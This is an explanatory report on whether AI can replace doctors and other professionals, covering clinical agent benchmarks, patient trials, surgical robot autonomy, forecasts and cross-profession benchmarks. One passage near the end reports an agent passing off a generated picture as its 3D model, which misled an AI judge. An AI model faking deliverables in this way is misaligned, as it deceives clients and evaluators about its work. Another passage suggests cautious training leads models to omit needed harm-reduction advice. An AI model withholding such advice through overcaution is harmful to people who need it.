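The calculation above treats every mistake as final, but an agent can often correct its mistakes. In one of Qiao and colleagues' tests, an agent clicked the wrong field while trying to save an order for a vaccine booster. The form stayed open, so the agent clicked "Save" and the record confirmed the order. GLM-5.3-Flash made errors using the screen on 156 tasks and still earned full marks on 53 of them.

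Suppose the 98% reliable agent finds and repairs three out of every four mistakes before they do damage. The underlying model makes as many mistakes as before, but only 0.5% of the agent's steps now end in an uncorrected error, and its success rate on 27-step tasks rises from 58% to 87%.

This depends on the agent being able to notice its errors. A record system returns an error message when an order lacks a required field, but it returned none when Claude misread the adrenal patient's condition. It also depends on timing. An agent can repeat a failed search without harming anyone, but cancelling a wrong prescription does not help a patient who has already taken the drug.

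In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) tested software that tracks an agent's progress, verifies its actions and helps it recover from errors. Across eight models and three settings, task success improved in 19 of the 24 combinations. On PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5's estimated chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts rose from 38% to 45%. Liu and colleagues had reported 57% on a similar measure without this software, so other differences in how researchers set up an agent can matter more. But on one set of administrative tasks, GPT-5.4 completed more of the individual steps with the software, while its overall success fell from 27% to 11%.

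Checking only the final answer can miss errors in the work behind it. Scale Labs' *CliniCARE-Bench* tested 16 agents that audit patient records, and the best was 76.1% accurate. When the graders counted only correct answers reached through a sound investigation, the agents' accuracy fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. Flawed work is especially risky in long-term care because later decisions rely on earlier notes. If Claude's plan for the adrenal patient had gone into a real record unchecked, the next doctor would have started from the wrong diagnosis.

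## Safety, uncertainty and results with real patients

Two systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in safety. Suppose two chatbots each give the right advice to 97 of 100 people with chest pain. The first sends three people with strained muscles to hospital, while the second tells three people with heart attacks to rest at home. An average score counts these errors equally. Diaz (2026) reports in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* that a Google agent for personal health tasks outperformed the company's general Gemini model, but that 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps.

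Before a hospital lets a system work alone, it needs to know how much harm the system's errors could do and whether the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. The hospital also needs evidence from real patients.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

Errors can be of commission, such as recommending a drug the patient is allergic to, or of omission, such as failing to order a test the patient needs. Omissions are usually harder for a busy reader to spot.

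*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured how often plans left out needed actions and how often they included actions that should be avoided. It used 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had written to Stanford specialists for advice, with details altered so that patients could not be identified. Language models proposed thousands of possible actions, which physicians checked and reduced to 4,249. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9. A plan should include any action rated 7 or more and avoid any rated 3 or less. An error counted as potentially severe only if all three agreed that it was.

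One of their simplified examples is an uncomplicated urinary infection. A good plan includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on which symptoms mean the patient should return. Opioids or a trip to the emergency department would be errors. Suppose a chatbot recommends the test and the antibiotic but omits the advice. Its precision is 100% because everything it recommended was right, but its recall is only 67% because it covered two of the three necessary actions. The benchmark's main score combines precision and recall and gives more weight to severe errors.

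Wu and colleagues' main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. The systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools did best, which adds to the mixed evidence on whether they or general-purpose models give better answers. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system's advice was safer than doing nothing.

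These percentages probably overstate the danger to a patient whose doctor reads the advice critically. The program that graded the answers often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. A generalist had found these cases difficult, and nobody observed actual harm.

Exam scores only partly predict this kind of safety. The first version of the study covered 31 models and found potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Safety scores were only moderately correlated with scores on tests of knowledge. Exam questions require one best answer, and a model can answer every question about urinary infections correctly but still not say when the patient should return.

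Safety also varies by topic within a single model. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on five of ten "golden hour" scenarios, which are emergencies where early treatment matters most. But it averaged 3.2 over repeated attempts at one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour safer for someone who may not stop). Four of the other five models averaged 0.2 or less on that scenario. This may be because developers train models to be cautious about such subjects, and a cautious answer can leave out what the person most needs to know.

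Irrelevant details can also make models perform worse. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of every case by changing facts, such as the patient's medical history, in ways that specialists agreed should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants.

### Confidence and new information

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the diagnoses to which it assigns 80% confidence should be correct. Two systems can be equally accurate but differ in calibration. Suppose each diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients correctly. The first reports 99% confidence every time, which doesn't help anyone find its 100 errors. The second reports 98% confidence for 800 patients and 58% for the other 200, and both figures match how often it is right. A clinic could let the second system handle the 800, accept about 16 errors and send the other 200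 patients to a doctor. Wu and colleagues warn that current models cannot reliably signal when they are unsure, although developers expect physicians to check every answer.

Uncertainty is greatest at the start of a case. The 2026 study by Rao and colleagues, which found that models settle on a diagnosis too early, also measured how well they list the alternatives. Given complete information, the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they failed to produce an adequate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, according to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest overall scores, at 78%, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital system behind the study. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

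A script concordance test examines how far a new fact changes someone's judgement. The test-taker reads a short case and a hypothesis, receives one more piece of information, and judges whether the hypothesis is now more or less likely. Experts answer the same question in advance. The usual scoring method gives full credit for the experts' most common answer and partial credit for any other answer an expert chose.

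For example, a doctor suspects a heart attack in a woman whose chest pain began 40 minutes ago. Her first troponin result is normal. Troponin takes hours to rise, so this is only weak evidence against a heart attack. Suppose ten cardiologists answer as follows:

| A heart attack is now | Experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Much less likely (−2) | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Less likely (−1) | 6 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
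| Neither more nor less likely (0) | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| More likely (+1) or much more likely (+2) | 0 | 0 |

A model that treats the normal result as nearly ruling out a heart attack will choose −2 and score 0.17. Its adjustment is in the right direction but much too large, and in an emergency department that mistake could lead staff to send the woman home.

McCoy and colleagues built a benchmark of 750 clinical reasoning questions from ten datasets in several countries (PC Med Project, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*). Language models beat medical students on it but did worse than residents and fully qualified doctors, according to Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the poor results to overconfidence.

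The study appeared in 2025, so its ranking of models against doctors may no longer hold. Its scoring method also rewards agreement with a panel of experts, so a model loses points for avoiding a misconception that most of them share.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

People who consult a chatbot at home have to describe the problem themselves and decide what to do with the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 1,298 people in the UK could do this. The participants read medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain them and chose a course of action, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked, such as a search engine.

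| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the group who chose their own source. They scored at least 60 points lower than the models alone at identifying the condition, but only about 12 points lower at choosing an action, partly because the models were mediocre at that.

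Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers, according to Nature Asia's summary (2026). Moderate error rates at several steps can combine to produce a very low score. Suppose users mention the decisive symptom 70% of the time, the model then suggests the right condition 95% of the time, and users pick it out from the other suggestions half the time. The chance that all three go well is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.50, or about 33%.

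The three models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. But more medical knowledge would mainly improve the middle step, which was already the strongest. To improve the other two, a model has to ask for missing facts and make its most important advice hard to overlook. Current chatbots may do this better, but the evidence on newer models is indirect and comes from doctors.

Wu and colleagues gave 101 US physicians six cases each, two of them with access to GPT-5.4. The physicians wrote better plans with the model than without it, but still scored below leading models working alone. They averaged only 1.8 rounds of messages with it per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had adopted everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's own. If trained physicians leave this much of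 a newer model's advice unused, members of the public probably do too.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE asks the questions itself, so it depends less on patients knowing what to mention. A study of AMIE with real patients, first released as a preprint, appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Of the 114 patients who started, 98 completed both the chat and their appointment.

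The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). In one chat, AMIE described a patient's past operation as upcoming. The absence of safety stops is reassuring but weak statistical evidence, because even if 3% of all such chats needed stopping, about one in 20 sets of 100 chats would have no stops.

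The patients were also at relatively low risk. Clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care, and Brodeur and colleagues excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. The woman with chest pain would probably not have qualified. Participants had to chat on a computer rather than a phone. They tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients.

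AMIE's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 56% of cases, and one of its top three did in 75%. The 90% reported earlier counts a match anywhere in its list of up to seven diagnoses. These figures may be slightly too high. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so AMIE was scored against a clinician's judgement, and the clinic had sent AMIE's list to the treating clinician before the appointment. AMIE tended to score higher in these cases than in those with a confirming test, perhaps because they were easier or because some clinicians had adopted its suggestion.

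Clinicians who had read the chat found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits. In 57% of visits, they thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether those changes were improvements.

### Nearly 10,000 patients in Kenya

A much larger study did have a comparison group. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of these officers to work with an AI tool and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

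The tool, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o. It read the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern. The officer could follow or ignore its advice. Neither the patients nor the researchers who phoned them afterwards knew which group each patient was in.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer, Njeri, heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She credits AI Consult, which double-checks her work, with helping her catch a problem she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

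The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. It happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the result was more common with AI. If the range in brackets includes 1, chance could explain the difference.

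| Result | Odds ratio with AI (95% range) |
|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the AI, but the odds ratio favours the AI. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and the odds ratio adjusts for differences between clinics and between officers. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. After adjustment, the best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, but anything from 13 fewer to one more was plausible.

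Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial of AI Consult to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The results make a benefit that large unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one. The clinics belonged to Penda Health, a private network that already audited its staff and gave them feedback, so there may have been less room for improvement than elsewhere. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help but had no part in the study.

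Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged about 92% safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. No serious harm was traced to the tool. Across both groups, six patients died and 27 went to hospital, too few to reveal a small difference in safety. The AI cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

### Better decisions and healthier patients

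A process measure records what clinicians did, such as whether they wrote down an appropriate diagnosis, while an outcome measure records what happened to the patient. An earlier study of AI Consult, covering nearly 40,000 visits, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. These are process measures, and improvements in them do not necessarily mean a similar fall in the number of patients who stayed ill.

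The tool's effect is probably much smaller than the Kenyan trial was designed to detect. Suppose treatment fails in 20 of every 1,000 patients, and bad treatment plans cause half of those failures. The rest happen despite good care, perhaps because the illness is severe or the patient cannot afford the medicine. A tool that prevents 13% of the failures caused by bad plans would spare about one patient in 1,000. The trial was designed to detect a benefit ten times as large.

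Some improvements also affect only the record. An officer may write a fuller note and still prescribe the same antibiotic, and correct antibiotic use did not measurably improve in the trial. Other benefits come too late to show in a 14-day result, because a problem such as a missed heart defect might cause no obvious trouble for months.

These are reasons to measure outcomes, but Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Researchers therefore often settle for process measures, even where patients are very ill. The registry entry *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* lists a combined count of medical errors as the main measure in a planned intensive care trial with 1,000 patients.

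Someone who expects AI to practise alone can fairly object that the Kenyan trial tested AI as an assistant to officers. In the reviewed visits, officers completely followed the advice in red alerts only 19.5% of the time and ignored it 23.2% of the time. Experts considered 71.6% of the officers' responses to the advice unjustified. A small effect could reflect unused advice as much as bad advice, and newer models would give better advice than GPT-4o.

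The reply removes one argument against autonomous AI but provides no evidence in favor of autonomy. An AI working alone would also have acted on its own unsafe advice, which an officer could reject, and it would have lacked the officer's examination. AI Consult worked only from Njeri's notes and never heard the baby's heart.

A few trials come closer to testing AI alone, and they have found benefits to patients. The voice assistant that adjusted insulin doses brought blood sugar under control in more patients than usual care did, although it followed fixed rules. Heinz and colleagues tested a generative AI chatbot, Therabot, on adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Cheng (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* that its users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting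 list.

Therabot was used under supervision, with staff monitoring its responses and contacting patients if something went wrong. People on a waiting list know that they are getting no treatment, which can make almost any help look effective. The trial is good evidence that the chatbot is better than waiting, which is the real alternative for many people with depression, but it did not compare the chatbot with a therapist.

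## Physical examination, surgery and nursing

Much clinical work requires a body, as Njeri's examination of the baby in Kenya did. A doctor presses on a swollen abdomen to feel whether the muscles tighten. Nurses draw blood, turn patients who cannot turn themselves and catch those who slip. A midwife has minutes to free a baby whose shoulder is stuck behind the mother's pelvis. When a patient's heart stops, somebody has to start pushing on the chest at once.

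Chatbots cannot do physical examinations, surgery or nursing, and robots do only small parts of this work. The most advanced research robots carry out short parts of operations on animals or animal organs, while people prepare the tissue or choose the steps.

### Why skill with text does not carry over

A model trained on thousands of notes that say "the abdomen is rigid" can learn what the finding suggests, but the notes don't record how hard the doctor pressed or how the muscle resisted. Surgical data have a similar gap. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a surgeon uses ordinary hand-held instruments, only the video is kept and the exact movements are lost.

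Video has been a poor way to measure an instrument's position. When Yee and colleagues estimated the position from the camera image, they were off by a median of 10.7 mm. In their simulator, timing faults that caused errors of about 2.7 mm in the recorded depth cut a robot's success rate at lifting the appendix from 81% to 19%.

Surgical robots record their own movements, but researchers can use little of this data. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million operations with the da Vinci robot in 2025, while the public collection of recordings that *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) analyses covers 99 gallbladder removals with a rival robot. Few recordings of any kind will include a sudden haemorrhage, when a surgeon's skill matters most.

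Bone keeps its shape between the scan and the cut, but soft tissue can deform. Scientific American's *The Surgical Singularity Is Approaching* describes the abdomen as soft, deformable and full of vessels and organs that a robot could damage. Organs also shift with each breath, and blood can hide them. According to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), autonomous robots had removed a complete tumour in only three studies. The first, in 2016, used rubber tumours in silicone pads. None of the three dealt with tracking a tumour while the surrounding tissue deformed, was cut apart and disappeared from view.

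Physical mistakes are also harder to reverse. An AI agent can cancel a wrong order if it notices in time, but a robot cannot undo a cut to the bile duct. Good scores on recorded operations do not guarantee safe movement either. Yee and colleagues trained several versions of their system, varying how much of the image-reading network could change during training. Across these versions, the error in predicting the surgeon's recorded movements fell slightly, from 0.152 to 0.142, while the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

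### Levels of surgical autonomy

Surgical robots have their own autonomy scale, from 0 to 5. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied Levels 1 to 5 to the 49 robots that the FDA cleared, in new or expanded versions, between 2015 and 2023.

| Level | Who does what | Example | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The surgeon operates without a robot | Ordinary keyhole surgery | – |
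| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement | da Vinci | 42 |
| 2: task autonomy | The robot carries out one set task under supervision | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet | 4 |
| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot plans the task for the individual patient and carries it out while the surgeon watches | TSolution One, which mills bone for joint replacements | 3 |
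| 4: high autonomy | The robot performs a whole procedure with minimal human help | None | 0 |
| 5: full autonomy | The robot operates without a surgeon | None | 0 |

A "robotic" operation is therefore usually one in which a surgeon moves the instruments by remote control. Sources differ on where the upper levels begin. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, because the machine cuts the tissue once the surgeon has approved the plan. Whichever rating is used, the machine follows a programmed sequence on a body part that staff have fixed in place or mapped beforehand, so even a Level 4 rating would be little evidence that it could cope with a bleeding abdomen.

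### The Johns Hopkins experiment

Surgeons remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year in the United States. At the critical stage, they clip and then cut the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies the gallbladder. Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins and Stanford reported in *SRT-H* (2025) that a robot had completed this stage on eight gallbladders from dead pigs without anyone taking over. The robot had not encountered any of these gallbladders in training.

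The robot learned by imitation. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how two research assistants with no clinical role, trained by a surgical resident, steered a da Vinci robot through the stage on 34 other gallbladders. They recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations, averaging about four seconds each. They practised with non-locking clips and without fully closing the scissors so that they could reuse each organ. They also put the instruments in the wrong place on purpose and recorded how to recover.

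Every three seconds, a planning model takes the five latest camera images and outputs an instruction in words, either the next step or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". A second model turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement.

The stage has 17 steps: one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to the starting position. The robot made and corrected mistakes, such as reaching for both tubes with a clip meant for one. According to the summary *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the planner was 95% accurate in determining whether a correction was needed but chose the right one of 18 possible corrections only 70% of the time. The robot probably succeeded anyway because the planner could follow a poor correction with a better one three seconds later.

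Eight successes out of eight is a small sample. A robot that failed in three operations out of ten would still have about a 6% chance of such a run. People also made the task easier by separating the tubes from the surrounding tissue beforehand, then reloading the clips and changing the tools. When building the training set, Hansen and colleagues discarded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct, which a surgeon would have to deal with in a patient.

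In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved its instruments less, and more smoothly, but took nearly 41% longer. Its instruments had been modified to make the movements without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon could use the same organs. The comparison therefore measured movement and speed, but not how securely the robot or the surgeon would have placed the clips.

For this one stage, the robot best fits Level 3. It chose its own next step, but Axel Krieger, one of its developers, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise and could take over at any time.

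### Live animals in 2026

In 2022 an earlier robot called STAR joined sections of intestine in four live pigs, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*.

Yee and colleagues went further in September 2026 with a robot that had learned from demonstrations. They clipped sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits, totaling just over two hours. Two general-purpose robot arms then attempted the operation on four other rabbits, cutting with an electric current.

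The robot removed the appendix in three of the four animals, working for 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, a safety system stopped an arm that had started in an awkward position, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four were alive a week later.

The surgeon still placed the instruments and pressed a key to tell the robot when to move from grasping to lifting to cutting. Yee and colleagues had built a program to recognise these phases from video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time with the camera used in the live operations. They do not claim full autonomy, and the experiment is closer to Level 2. Their robot coped with a living body, unlike the Johns Hopkins robot, but it made fewer of its own decisions.

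In July 2026 UC San Diego announced a more eye-catching experiment with less autonomy, in which surgeons used humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from live pigs. The surgeons controlled the robots remotely (Level 1). The robots needed recalibrating several times, and the operations took much longer than with existing surgical robots. According to *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), the team switched to conventional keyhole surgery for the clipping because no clip applier fitted the robots.

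*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients. Bone mills and eye lasers do operate on people, but they follow a plan approved by a surgeon and do not have to work out the next step as the scene changes.

### Nursing, blood samples and ultrasound

Drawing blood poses the problems of surgery on a smaller scale, because veins roll and patients flinch. Engineers have built machines that find a vein with infrared light or ultrasound and insert the needle. Other robots hold an ultrasound probe against the skin, often with a specialist steering remotely. Both tasks are narrow, and the patient keeps fairly still. On hospital wards, robots mainly carry medicines, linen and samples. Washing a confused patient or helping someone out of bed is much harder, since the patient may grab the rail,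 lose balance or change their mind halfway.

Researchers are automating some of the surgical assistant's work. In *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026), a robot arm held the camera inside a live pig and kept it pointed at the instruments while a surgeon operated by hand. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested robots that follow the surgeon's thread during stitching, and concluded that such help is feasible. An assistant's mistake is often easier to undo than a surgeon's. If the camera drifts, for example, the surgeon can stop and move it back.

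Automation can start with the more senior job. The Johns Hopkins robot did the surgeon's clipping and cutting, while people reloaded its clips and changed its tools, which is normally a surgical nurse's work.

### Forecasts of AI surgeons

The best-known forecast for surgery comes from a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). It gave an even chance that AI would outperform human surgeons by 2053. Respondents estimated when unaided machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not hospitals used them. Estimates varied by where respondents had studied as undergraduates, from about 2047 for Asia to 2057 for North America and 2062 for Europe.

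Grace and others repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, again with surgeons among the occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers' forecasts had generally moved earlier. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. For every occupation, the 2023 forecast was 2116. The surgeon forecasts use the occupation wording, so the same researchers might have given an earlier date for the tasks that surgeons perform.

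Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have predicted when a much smaller event will happen, the first fully autonomous surgery or procedure on a human. In June 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first fully autonomous surgery or procedure be performed* (2023) was July 2032, with a 25% chance by February 2029. A year later, what appears to be the same question had a median of May 2032 from 52 forecasters, according to the related questions listed beside Metaculus' *When will AI independently prescribe the majority of medication in the U.S.?*. The Johns Hopkins result came out between those two dates, but the median moved only two months earlier. The forecast depends heavily on what counts as a "procedure". If laser eye surgery counted, the event would already have happened, so the forecasters presumably have something more demanding in mind.

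In a podcast interview published on January 6, 2026, Elon Musk said that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, could surpass human surgeons within three years, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Be Better Surgeons Than Humans* (2026). He added that there would probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons than surgeons on Earth. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told The Independent that Musk was "too optimistic" and that it would be many years before robots could widely perform major surgery.

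| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Machines could do a surgeon's whole job better and more cheaply | Even chance by 2053 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | One fully autonomous operation or procedure on a person | Median of May 2032 |
| Musk, January 2026 | Humanoid robots outperform surgeons and outnumber them | About 2029 |

The survey and Metaculus forecasts are compatible, since a first operation could come decades before a machine can do the whole job. Musk's forecast is hard to reconcile with either, because he expects a worldwide fleet of robot surgeons by about the date at which Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of even one autonomous operation.

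Developers' dates in this field have slipped before. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* reported that in 2016 a member of the STAR team hoped to see its technology in commercial devices within a few years. Lee and colleagues found that the FDA cleared no new Level 3 robot between 2016 and 2023. Musk suggested in 2022 that Optimus might be on sale in 2023, but by 2024 his target was 2026.

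Musk supports his forecast by comparing robot surgeons to LASIK, in which a computer-controlled laser reshapes the eye. He said he would not want even the best ophthalmologist to do it with a hand-held laser (Fortune, 2026). The comparison is fair for operations in which staff can hold the target still and plan every cut in advance, but a humanoid robot in an ordinary operating room would also have to handle operations that don't meet those conditions.

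## From a doctor's skills to most professional work

Most professional jobs demand far less physical skill than surgery or nursing. A system that matched doctors in questioning, diagnosis and planning might therefore be close to doing those jobs, depending on how much of its ability is specific to medicine. Accountants, lawyers and engineers also question clients, plan and explain, but they need different knowledge and learn about their mistakes in different ways.

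### What would carry over

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, describes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asks whether she would pay less tax by selling it in October 2026 or January 2027. Owners who have lived in a home for at least two of the five years before a sale can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would qualify, but it didn't mention that Anna would lose the exclusion if the sale was delayed past August 2027.

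The agent's mistake was an omission, like most severe errors in AI medical advice. A system that had learned to look for what people need to know but haven't asked about might do better with Anna too, provided it knew the tax rule.

| Skill | With a patient | With Anna | What the system must learn afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | When did the pain begin? | When did you move out? | Which facts change the answer |
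| Planning | Orders the urgent test first | Fits the sale around the deadline | Which delays are costly |
| Using tools | Searches a record and places an order | Searches accounts and fills in a return | The software and its rules |
| Explaining | Says why she needs the drug | Says why the date matters | What clients usually misunderstand |

Evidence for this kind of transfer comes mostly from within medicine. In Google's *ResidencyRL* study, practice on single consultations improved an agent's follow-up care, but the researchers did not test the agent on tax or law. General-purpose models have also answered medical questions better than some clinical products. This shows that broad training can help with medicine, but not that medical training helps with other work.

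Feedback may be harder to supply than knowledge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Doctors may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and a tax adviser may never hear about a missed deadline. Google avoided this delay in medicine by generating thousands of simulated patients. To do the same for another profession, developers would need realistic simulated clients and a reliable way to score the advice.

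### Comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, is the best-known test across professions. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew from their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They could sometimes identify a model by its style, and Grok's work occasionally mentioned Grok by name.

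In 2025 the experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's products as at least as good as the professional's. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 later reached parity with the professionals and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, yet AI's economic effects remained muted.

The test's limits help explain this. GDPval's occupations include registered nurses, but its tasks cover only work that nurses can do on a computer. A model can earn credit for a written care plan without being able to turn a patient in bed. GDPval also has the same weakness as a medical vignette, because its instructions contain all the context and its tasks exclude communication between people.

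In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing benchmark fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the most capable models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so a high average across professions can hide a weak result in one of them.

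APEX, a benchmark from the company Mercor, tests AI models on 100 cases each from medicine, law, finance and consulting. In one medical case, the model reads a patient's records and decides whether a dose should change when liver tests are stable. Mercor's *Will AI replace doctors?* reports a top score of 71.6% on the general practitioner cases as of July 2026, with most leading models between 58% and 67%. Experts wrote the marking criteria, but Mercor gives no score for doctors on the same cases.

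Mercor concludes that AI will assist doctors rather than replace them, and that their expertise will become more valuable for building AI. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells training data and the labour of such experts to AI developers. The scores are still useful for comparing models, but they are weak evidence about how many doctors will have jobs.

### Whole projects and ordinary office work

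*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could complete 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The automation rate is the share of projects for which human judges decide that a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

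When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, which the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan reported was the rate on the 218 projects Fable 5 had attempted before US export controls interrupted the test. The later figure of 15.8% represents 38 of the full 240 projects.

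Some of the improvement came from a better setup. A second agent now reviews each product as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision, and each project gets up to 24 hours. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the other models' allowance, because it costs more to run. But the setup cannot explain the whole rise, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% in the same round of testing.

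One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of her engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models' but still had crude prongs that a jeweller would reject. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built to replace the human judges overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch a faked picture, and current agents are weak at using 3D software.

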